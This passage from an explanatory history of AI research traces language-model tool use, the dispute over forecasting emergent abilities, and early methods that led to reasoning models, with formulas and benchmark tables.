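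A month later, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a Google chatbot that could use a calculator, a translator and a search system. The chatbot drafted a reply, then checked it. If the draft gave the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the model could write a query beginning with "TS", for toolset, and the surrounding program would send it to all three tools. The calculator and translator would return nothing because they could not handle the query, while the search system would return 35. The model could then write another query or begin its output with "User", which sent the corrected reply to the person. In one example, the researchers set a limit of four queries to prevent an endless loop.

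LaMDA learned to look up information by training on 40,000 turns of conversation in which crowdworkers had looked up its claims and corrected them. Known sources supported 73% of its replies that made factual claims, a far lower share than for people with the same search tools. The model determined when to send a query and what to put in it, but adding a very different kind of tool would probably have required more human examples.

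### Making the method general, 2022 and 2023

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, May 2022), from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, argued that the limits of language models called for systems that join several neural models to separate modules for knowledge and exact reasoning. The paper was mainly about how to design such systems, though the company also built one, called Jurassic-X.

In the same month, Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google published *TALM*, which reduced the need for human examples. Their model started with a few demonstrations of tool use and then trained on its own successful attempts. Schick and colleagues later pointed out that it did this only while being fine-tuned for particular tasks.

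*ReAct*, published in October 2022 by Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google, added tools to chain-of-thought prompting, mostly without training the model further. Its prompts contained worked examples that alternated between a written thought, an action and the result of that action. To find out which of two people was born first, a model could write that it needed the first person's birth date, search for it, read the result, and then do the same for the second person. With only one or two examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on a text game about household tasks and by 10 points on a simulated shopping site.

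*WebGPT* had argued that a model trained only on ordinary text could not use the paper's browser, because it would not know the format of the commands. *ReAct* showed that a prompt could teach a large model such a format. As with written steps, part of the ability was already present before anyone found the right prompt.

*Toolformer*, from Meta in February 2023, asked whether a model could learn from its own predictions when a tool was useful. Schick and colleagues started with ordinary web pages and the open model GPT-J. For each tool, they gave the model a prompt with a few examples and had it insert possible calls into the pages. They ran all these calls, then kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict. For a call at position i, they measured the loss on the text from there on:

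L(z) = −Σ w_(j−i) · log p(x_j | z, x_1, …, x_(j−1)), summed over j from i to the end

Here x_j is the token at position j, and z is extra text placed in front of the passage. The weights w add up to one and shrink to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help with the words right after it. The researchers computed this loss with three versions of z:

- L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result.
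- L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with z empty and one with z containing the call but no result.

They kept the call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold set separately for each tool. Including the call without its result in the comparison matters because the wording of a question can itself give away what comes next. The test credits the tool only with what its answer adds.

For a sentence about the length of the Nile, looking up the answer lowered the loss by 2.08, making the tokens that followed about eight times as probable on average (e^2.08 ≈ 8). Dividing 85 by 23 in a medical text that went on to mention an unrelated 65% scored −0.02. The test was also sometimes wrong. A search for "fast train success" scored 0.92 even though it returned facts about a pop song that had nothing to do with the page.

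Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-J on the pages with the surviving calls. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models received no worked examples. The third column shows the fine-tuned model with its tools switched off.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Word problems (SVAMP) | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
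| Missing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

A calculator allowed Toolformer to beat GPT-3, a model 25 times its size, at school arithmetic. The comparison favors Toolformer, because GPT-3 was not prompted to write out its steps. GPT-3 still scored much higher on TriviaQA, where Toolformer relied on a simple Wikipedia search.

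Schick and colleagues also tried the method on four GPT-2 models. Tools other than the search engine made little difference to the smallest models but began to help at 775 million parameters. Models of that size existed in 2019, so size alone does not explain why tool use arrived when it did.

Toolformer learned to use tools by a more general method than LaMDA, but could do less with them. It could make only one call per question, and could not pass one tool's result to another or refine a search. It also called a tool on only 8.5% of one set of factual questions until the researchers changed the rule for choosing tokens, so that a call began whenever its opening bracket was among the ten most likely next tokens.

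By 2023, there was enough research on tool use for a survey, *Augmented Language Models*. It described how easily tools could be added to a language model as special tokens, and used "action" to mean a call that changes something in the outside world.

### Plugins, function calling and Auto-GPT, 2023

On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the chatbot call outside services such as travel and shopping sites. It also introduced a web browser and a tool for running Python code. By June, when OpenAI added function calling for developers, the loop from the research papers had become a standard product feature. In function calling, a developer describes the available functions, the model replies with the name of one and the values to give it, and the developer's program runs it.

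The amount of warning depends on which precursor one counts. *Neural Programmer* came more than seven years before plugins, the calculator annotations in GSM8K 17 months before, *WebGPT* 15 months, *LaMDA* 14 months, *ReAct* five months and *Toolformer* six weeks. *WebGPT* was probably the most useful signal, because it came from the company that later released plugins, reported measured results, and used a tool whose value ordinary people could see.

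The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT a week after the plugins announcement. It required no new model or training. A user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to plan, choose a command such as searching the web or writing a file, and read the result. Within weeks, Auto-GPT became one of the most popular projects on GitHub.

Auto-GPT drew this attention well before agents were reliable, partly because it was free to download and anyone with access to OpenAI's models could try it. Users could also give it any goal, which made its possible uses easy to imagine. Most people had never watched a program plan and act by itself, so a recording of one successful run was impressive, but it did not show how many other runs had failed. Finding out how often Auto-GPT finished the job required a benchmark.

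WebArena, a benchmark of this kind, appeared that summer, with tasks on realistic copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. A leading agent based on GPT-4 completed 14% of them, compared with 78% for people, according to *WorkArena* (2024). If a task took ten independent steps, these figures would correspond to about 82% accuracy per step for the agent and 98% for people. Such an agent would look competent at any single step but still fail most tasks.

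*LifeMem* (September 2026) tests language-model agents that click, type and select options to carry out multi-step instructions on pages from real websites such as Airbnb and Twitter. The simpler of its two web benchmarks is MiniWoB++, an extension of the *World of Bits* tasks that includes logging in and booking flights.

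## Could smaller models have foretold the jumps? The dispute since 2022

Large models often did well on tasks where smaller ones had scored almost nothing. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether the smaller models' results could have been used to predict this. Some argue that certain abilities appear abruptly, so extrapolation misses them. Others reply that the tests were too coarse to show the smaller models' progress. Several groups have made forecasts and checked them.

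### The claim of June 2022

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that only larger models have. The idea goes back to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. On a chart of score against model size, the score for an emergent ability stays at chance up to some size, then rises well above chance. Anyone who extended the flat part of the line would forecast no improvement.

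One of their examples is answering questions in Persian, a task from BIG-Bench, which collects more than 200 tests from many researchers. GPT-3 models began to answer the questions at around 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA models only at around 68 billion. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on the model family, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

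Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one solved example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM also reads only from left to right, but it beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's training computation. After seeing smaller models fail, experts had proposed a design change that proved unnecessary. Greater scale was not necessary either, because a different way of prompting had already lifted GPT-3 above chance.

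Wei and colleagues saw that scoring might explain part of the pattern. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models gave the right answer rose with size, even while their scores stayed near chance. But this rise did not predict the size at which scores would jump. Scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right.

### Rescoring the same answers

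Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers choose to score the answers. They collected answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems from the four sizes of GPT-3 then available to the public, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They scored the same answers in two ways.

The usual score, accuracy, counts an answer only if every digit is right, and on this score the longer answers showed the familiar jump. The other score, token edit distance, counts how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, the expected distance is roughly

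L × (1 − p)

With five tokens, the distance falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5 as p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, so equal gains in p reduce the distance by equal amounts. On this measure, the GPT-3 models improved gradually.

They also wrote more test questions, because a test of 100 questions cannot measure a success rate much below 1%. With enough questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

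Schaeffer and colleagues went through the BIG-Bench results to see how often the jumps depended on the choice of score. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench appeared under just two scores, exact match with the right answer and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the right option is the most probable. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from giving the right answer 100%.

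"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) also reports creating a jump on purpose. The researchers trained image networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Some jumps may also be due to chance, because BIG-Bench offers tens of thousands of combinations of task, score and model family in which to find one.

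The experiment shows that a jump in accuracy can hide steady progress. It is weaker evidence that the progress was predictable, because there was no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, the range where testing the curve mattered most. Schaeffer and colleagues warned against reading their paper as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported objections from other scientists that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

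Another objection is that, in practice, people usually care about the all-or-nothing score, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong and a program with one wrong token may not run. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may find the smooth score only after they have seen the jump, in which case it would explain the jump only in hindsight. To use the smooth score as a warning, forecasters have to choose it in advance and have a way to convert it back into the all-or-nothing score.

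### Jumps that remain

Some jumps still appear when performance is measured with a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined snapshots of models saved during training, using MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain level.

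The paper therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. In the version quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This would help developers, who can predict a future model's loss quite well. But someone first has to find the loss at which the ability appears, which normally requires a model that already has the ability.

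Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a training run's random choices. It scored each model by its loss on the worst token in the answer. This loss varies continuously, but the models still fell into two separate groups, with few in between. For a task like this, a forecast can at best give the probability that a model of a given size will have the ability.

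*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found sudden changes at the same point in training across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers do not yet know which of the others reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanism.

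In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five model families and twelve benchmarks to trace a further problem with multiple-choice tests. To be right, a model must give the correct option more probability than each of the wrong ones. If the probability of the correct option rises from 10% to 20% while that of one wrong option rises from 8% to 25%, the model now chooses the wrong option even though its probability for the correct one has doubled.

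One study measured how closely each question's score followed training computation. On a set of school science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the correct option's probability. It exceeded 0.75 for only about 40% when the score was that probability relative to those of the other options. Accuracy followed computation even less closely, and using the Brier score did not solve the problem. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too.

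### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts made before the model had finished training. The company fitted a scaling law to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately.

It also forecast an ability, using the HumanEval programming problems. The models for this forecast had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The fitted formula was

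−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is the computation used in training, α and k are fitted constants, and the average is over a set of problems. The logarithm makes progress visible at low pass rates, because going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts as much as going from one in ten to certainty.

The formula cannot handle a pass rate of zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

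This is good evidence that an ability can be forecast across a thousandfold increase in computation once small models show traces of it, but it doesn't show whether abilities they lack completely can be forecast.

The same report includes Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was worth taking when its outcome suggests the wrong answer. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a straight extrapolation would have predicted a further decline.

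OpenAI published its forecasts along with GPT-4, so outsiders got no advance notice from them. It planned to record predictions for a range of abilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

### Predicting one test from many others

Outsiders usually cannot train a series of models, but they can test models that others have released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 models from 21 families. Their method has four main steps:

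1. **Collect ordinary benchmark scores.** They gathered each model's results on eight tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills.
2. **Reduce the scores to three numbers.** Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component was roughly a measure of general ability and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together they explained about 97%.
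3. **Check the link to computation.** Within each family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same amount.
4. **Fit an S-shaped curve to the new task.** They predicted a model's score on that task from its three components S₁, S₂ and S₃:

score ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

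The β values and α are constants fitted to the weaker models. The function σ is a sigmoid, a curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. As x goes from −5 to −3, −1, 1 and 3, the score goes from 0.7% to 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. This looks like a jump when only a few models are tested over a wide range of sizes. But the first two scores are enough to determine the curve, provided the test can measure them accurately and x continues to rise at the same rate.

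They tried the method on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For most tests, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more computation than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. They used a lower computation cutoff for the two arithmetic tasks because many of the 47 models already did them almost perfectly.

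All four tasks followed smooth curves. The forecasts were often accurate even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance, and they were much better than forecasts based on computation alone. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, then tested them that September on 20 newer models. The formulas predicted the results well, including those of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

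Predicting a jump by fitting a curve requires enough models and a good measure of their general ability. GPT-3's smaller versions alone would not have been enough. A sigmoid fitted to the six smallest models' scores on three-digit addition, with model size as the only input, predicts about 4% for the largest model, which scored 80%.

The method predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on others, so it works best for a model that already exists. Forecasting a future model's score requires first predicting the model's three components from the computation its developer plans to use. A real forecaster would also have to guess which abilities to look for, whereas the study used four tasks already known to improve with size.

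### Fine-tuning a small model to see further

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case, in which every available model scores at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more training examples make it appear in even weaker ones. Cobbe's fine-tuned model of 2021 fits this pattern, since it solved more GSM8K problems than LaMDA, which was over 20 times its size and had written steps in its prompt.

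Snell and colleagues turned this into a forecast by working backwards. They fine-tuned snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples and recorded the training loss at which each version began to beat chance. They described performance with the formula

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. The value of E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

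E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The resulting E is a forecast of the loss at which an ordinary, unmodified model will begin to do the task.

They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. For MMLU and GSM8K, the method could predict results for models trained with about four times as much computation, and for the other two benchmarks, about twice as much. The largest GPT-3 model used 13 times as much training computation as the 13-billion-parameter version, so a fourfold range would not have reached it.

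Snell and colleagues also made a prediction about the APPS programming problems, which were still beyond the models they had. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. They predicted that a similar model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because no such model existed. They also doubted that fine-tuning on a single task would work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

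### Trends that change with the experiment

All these methods assume that a pattern seen in smaller models will continue. Lourie and colleagues found a close fit to a linear law for only 18 of 46 tasks, and sorted the other 28 by how they departed from it. On some tasks, performance fell as models grew, or rose and then fell. Others showed only noise, no trend, or a sudden breakthrough.

Small changes in the experiment could change the result. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed an irregular curve in one set of experiments and a smooth one in another that used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but another group's models, which covered a wider range, showed one.

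Even the text used to measure loss mattered. On a question-answering test, one collection of training text looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. A developer who wants to use such a law as a warning therefore has to check that it holds for the particular task, data and test format.

### A circuit that forms during training

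The forecasts discussed so far compare different models. Researchers can also watch a single model during training if they know which internal parts an ability depends on. The best-studied such part is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked to learning from the prompt.

An attention head is a part of a transformer that decides which earlier tokens to draw information from. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". This takes two heads in different layers:

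1. A previous-token head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The first "sat" now carries the information that it followed "cat".
2. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head looks for a token whose record says "cat". It finds "sat" and makes that word more probable as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training. Because the second head needs the first head's output, a one-layer model cannot form this circuit.

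Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed early and quickly. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and a bump appeared in the loss curve. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the benefit of earlier text.

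"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. The evidence is strong for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for large ones. The evidence also concerns a broad measure, the fall in loss as the text gets longer, so it does not fully explain how GPT-3 translated text or added numbers from a few examples.

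### Forecasting from the first part of the circuit

The induction head depends on the simpler previous-token head, which should therefore form first. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether the appearance of the simpler head could predict when the full ability would arrive.

Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language containing repeated passages. The ability to continue repeated text appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Models in which the head formed early also gained the ability early, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

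The best alarm based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median warning came only 50 steps ahead, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

A useful alarm must also not go off when a model will not gain the ability. Howe therefore trained models that could not acquire it. Ten were trained on the same language without repetition, so they had no reason to learn the ability, and five had only one layer. The alarm did not go off for any of them.

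Howe then designed a "trap" language to make the alarm fail. In this language, knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats, so the simpler head is useful to a model even without copying. The alarm went off falsely in all ten models that could not learn to continue repeated text. Howe had also prepared a stricter alarm, which required the head and the first signs of copying behaviour together. It produced no false alarms and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice in the ten trap-language models that did gain the ability.

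| Models that could not gain the ability | Number | False alarms from the simpler head alone | False alarms from the combined signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language without repetition | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Trap language | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The original alarm also passed two tests in which Howe fixed the forecasting rule before training the models. The ability arrived within the predicted 300-step window in all 10 models of the first test, which used a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 models of the second, which used a new artificial language. But halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, more than doubled the delay between the head appearing and the ability arriving. Howe then replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that the ability would arrive at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm goes off. This rule succeeded in all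 five models of a third test.

The experiment guards unusually well against false alarms, but the timing was not very hard to predict. Guessing about 6,500 steps every time would have been within 15% of the correct figure for all 30 original models. The better evidence comes from the changed settings and from the models that could not learn the skill.

Howe also found the same order of events in public models from three families, with up to about a billion parameters. One OLMo 2 model had the simpler head after a billion training tokens but still lacked the ability. Pythia models gained the ability after about 2 billion tokens of a 300-billion-token training run. If the same 15% applied there, the advance notice would last only about a thousandth of the run.

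Applying this to a leading company's model would be much harder. Researchers know the circuit behind induction, but not the circuits behind most abilities that worry them. A company also trains its largest model once, with no matching runs in which the ability is blocked. In related experiments on small networks, Howe tried a signal that required no labels for the ability. At first the signal seemed to appear long before the ability did, but it failed its confirmation test because it also appeared in models that never gained the ability.

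### Google DeepMind's case that large jumps are rare

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that developers can plan for dangerous abilities by extrapolating. It assumes that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. Progress could still be sudden in calendar time if AI starts to do much of the research, because research effort would then increase quickly.

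Part of the argument comes from the history of technology. When thousands of people work to improve something, they divide the work into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one of them often leaves the others as bottlenecks, or adds only a little to the overall improvement. Searches of the historical record have found only a few huge jumps.

In studies of language models, average scores have been easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the target model's computation. Lourie found irregular trends on most of the individual tasks in the same results, so an average can be predictable even when most of the tasks in it are irregular. David Owen's forecasts of scores averaged over large benchmarks were off by up to 20 points for a tenfold increase in computation.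 Such forecasts may be accurate enough to rule out a jump from chance to mastery, but 20 points is a wide margin for deciding when to add a safeguard.

Google DeepMind also searched for tasks on which performance had risen from chance to above 90% in one step. It found only a few, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect. Both steps involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computation, so the change might have been predictable from models of intermediate size.

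The argument is about general ability, and it allows for surprises that are narrow, infrequent and not too large. According to the argument, serious harm usually requires a complex plan, so a model that suddenly becomes excellent at one part will still fail at another. This is less reassuring if people or ordinary software can supply the missing parts. For example, a model that could suddenly find security flaws would not have to be good at everything else.

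### Which surprises these methods can anticipate

These methods mainly address abilities that appear as a model gets larger. Forecasts extend furthest when small models already succeed occasionally, as on HumanEval. When all available models perform at chance, fine-tuning can extend the forecast to models trained with two to four times as much compute. Both approaches work only if someone has chosen the right task beforehand.

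Forecasting methods help less with abilities that people discover in an existing model. Ruan and colleagues could predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger models, but only because others had already found the technique. Fine-tuning may show that a model is close to an ability, but not which prompt will bring it out. Google DeepMind warns about such discoveries in particular, because a technique that works through ordinary access could give every user a new ability at once, before anyone has tested its safety. Players of AI Dungeon made such a discovery in 2020.

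Forecasters may have no relevant curve to extrapolate when a training method is new. Testing more sizes of GPT-3, for example, would not have shown how much training on code would help, but small Codex models would have, since their scores rose gradually with size. Forecasters can predict this kind of jump only after someone has tried the new method on a small model and published the result.

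## Training models to reason, 2016 to 2025

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Reasoning models became widely known in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, and in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described its training. By then, researchers had long known that game-playing programs get stronger when they search longer before a move. For three years, they had also been getting better answers from language models by using more computing power on each question. These results pointed towards reasoning models but did not show how large the gain would be.

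### The jump in scores

The best-known scores come from AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States. The table compares each reasoning model with an earlier model from the same company, using figures from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. All rows except the last give the percentage of correct answers.

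| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3 | 74.4 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4 | 83.3 | – | 86.7 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 | 90.2 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 77.3 | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces programming contests, rating | 808 | 1,673 | 1,134 | 2,029 |

Comparisons between the two companies are loose, because each ran its own tests. DeepSeek measured 74.6% for GPT-4o on MATH, well above OpenAI's figure.

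OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against computing power used in training and the other against computing power used to answer. In both, accuracy rose smoothly as computing power grew by constant factors. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, found the second chart more striking because the gains from longer thinking were at least as large as those from more training. R1 also used far more text per answer than earlier models. On 366 problems from competitions held in 2024, it wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

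The gains were uneven. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, o1 scored 90.8% against GPT-4o's 88.0%. People comparing answers did not prefer an early version of o1 on some writing tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on visual puzzles, found only modest scores on those puzzles.

### Search in games, 2016 to 2021

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Before each move, it explored a tree of possible continuations, using neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. Its successor AlphaZero also used this search in training. A network plays better with search than without it, so games played with search give it better moves to learn from. The improved network then makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

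Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between using computing power for training and using it during play. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Over the range where performance was improving, a player needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two thirds of the games.

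Jared Kaplan, who had led work on scaling laws for language models, suggested also varying the size of the search during play. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training could replace about a fifteenfold increase in computing power during play, with no change in strength. If a player needs 225 units of computing power during play to reach a given strength, ten times as much training cuts this to 15 units, and a hundred times as much cuts it to one. No further substitution is possible once the search covers only a single position.

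More search can also replace training, which matters because a single move costs so little. Suppose training costs $1 million and choosing a move costs one cent. Ten times as much training would add $9 million, while fifteen times as much search would add 14 cents per move, so search would be the cheaper way to reach the higher level for the first 64 million moves. Jones had thought of computing power during play as much cheaper than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play in every position.

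*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) accurately extrapolated Jones's curves to larger searches, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling with training in Connect Four and Pentago. The rules of Hex determine who has won, so every game gave AlphaZero a correct result to learn from, but most questions people ask a language model have no comparable rule for judging the answer.

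### Choosing among many answers, 2021 and 2022

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a model's answer can be checked against it. In October 2021, six months after Jones's paper, Cobbe and colleagues used this to get better results from a language model at answer time. Jones had thanked one of them, Jacob Hilton, for advice.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) fine-tuned a model on school word problems, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution correct if its final answer was right. The paper then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict from a solution's text whether it was correct. For a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

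"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) reported that, with enough training problems, using a verifier to choose among a model's solutions raised the score about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The paper estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10^16 parameters, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. Its section "Test Time Compute" showed that accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to 400, and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that fools the verifier. OpenAI later used a similar method with o1, whose AIME score rose from 74% to 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

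*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) showed that sampling 40 chains of thought for each question and taking the most common final answer improved arithmetic in all four models tested. Mistaken chains tend to reach a wider range of answers than correct ones, which can differ in their steps but usually end at the same number. The correct answer can therefore win the vote even if the model reaches it only 30% of the time, as long as no single wrong answer comes up as often. If one wrong answer comes up 35% of the time, voting will tend to select it.

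Voting is of limited help on hard problems. Voting over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only four points. Guo and colleagues explain that the attempts are independent, so none can build on another or correct its mistakes. A model can do both in a single long chain of thought, but it has to learn to use the extra length.

### Learning from successful reasoning, 2022

In March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on reasoning it had written itself. They started with the open model GPT-J and a set of questions with known answers. The loop has five steps:

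1. Put about ten worked examples in the prompt and have the model write reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discard the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and have it write reasoning that leads there. Keep this reasoning if it reaches the answer, but remove the hint.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept.
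5. Return to the first step with the fine-tuned model, and continue until the scores stop improving.

Without the third step, the model would learn nothing from questions it could not yet solve.

Leaving that step aside, the loop is close to reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the standard rule changes the weights in the direction

Σ E[reward × ∇ log p(reasoning, answer | question)]

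where the sum runs over the questions, E is the average over the model's attempts, and ∇ log p is the change in the weights that would make an attempt more probable. An attempt with a reward of 0 drops out of the average, which has the same effect as discarding it. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out this connection themselves. They also named their inspiration, expert iteration, a 2017 method in which a network learns to imitate a slower, stronger player. Their paper thus linked training methods from games to written reasoning two and a half years before o1.

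The results were mixed. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the trained model scored 72.5%, against 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone and 73.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. On the school word problems Cobbe had used, it scored only 10.7%, against 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers alone. GPT-2 was too weak for the method to work even on addition. Sampling more varied reasoning lowered performance, because more faulty reasoning reached the right answer by luck and entered the training data.

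### Marking every step, 2023

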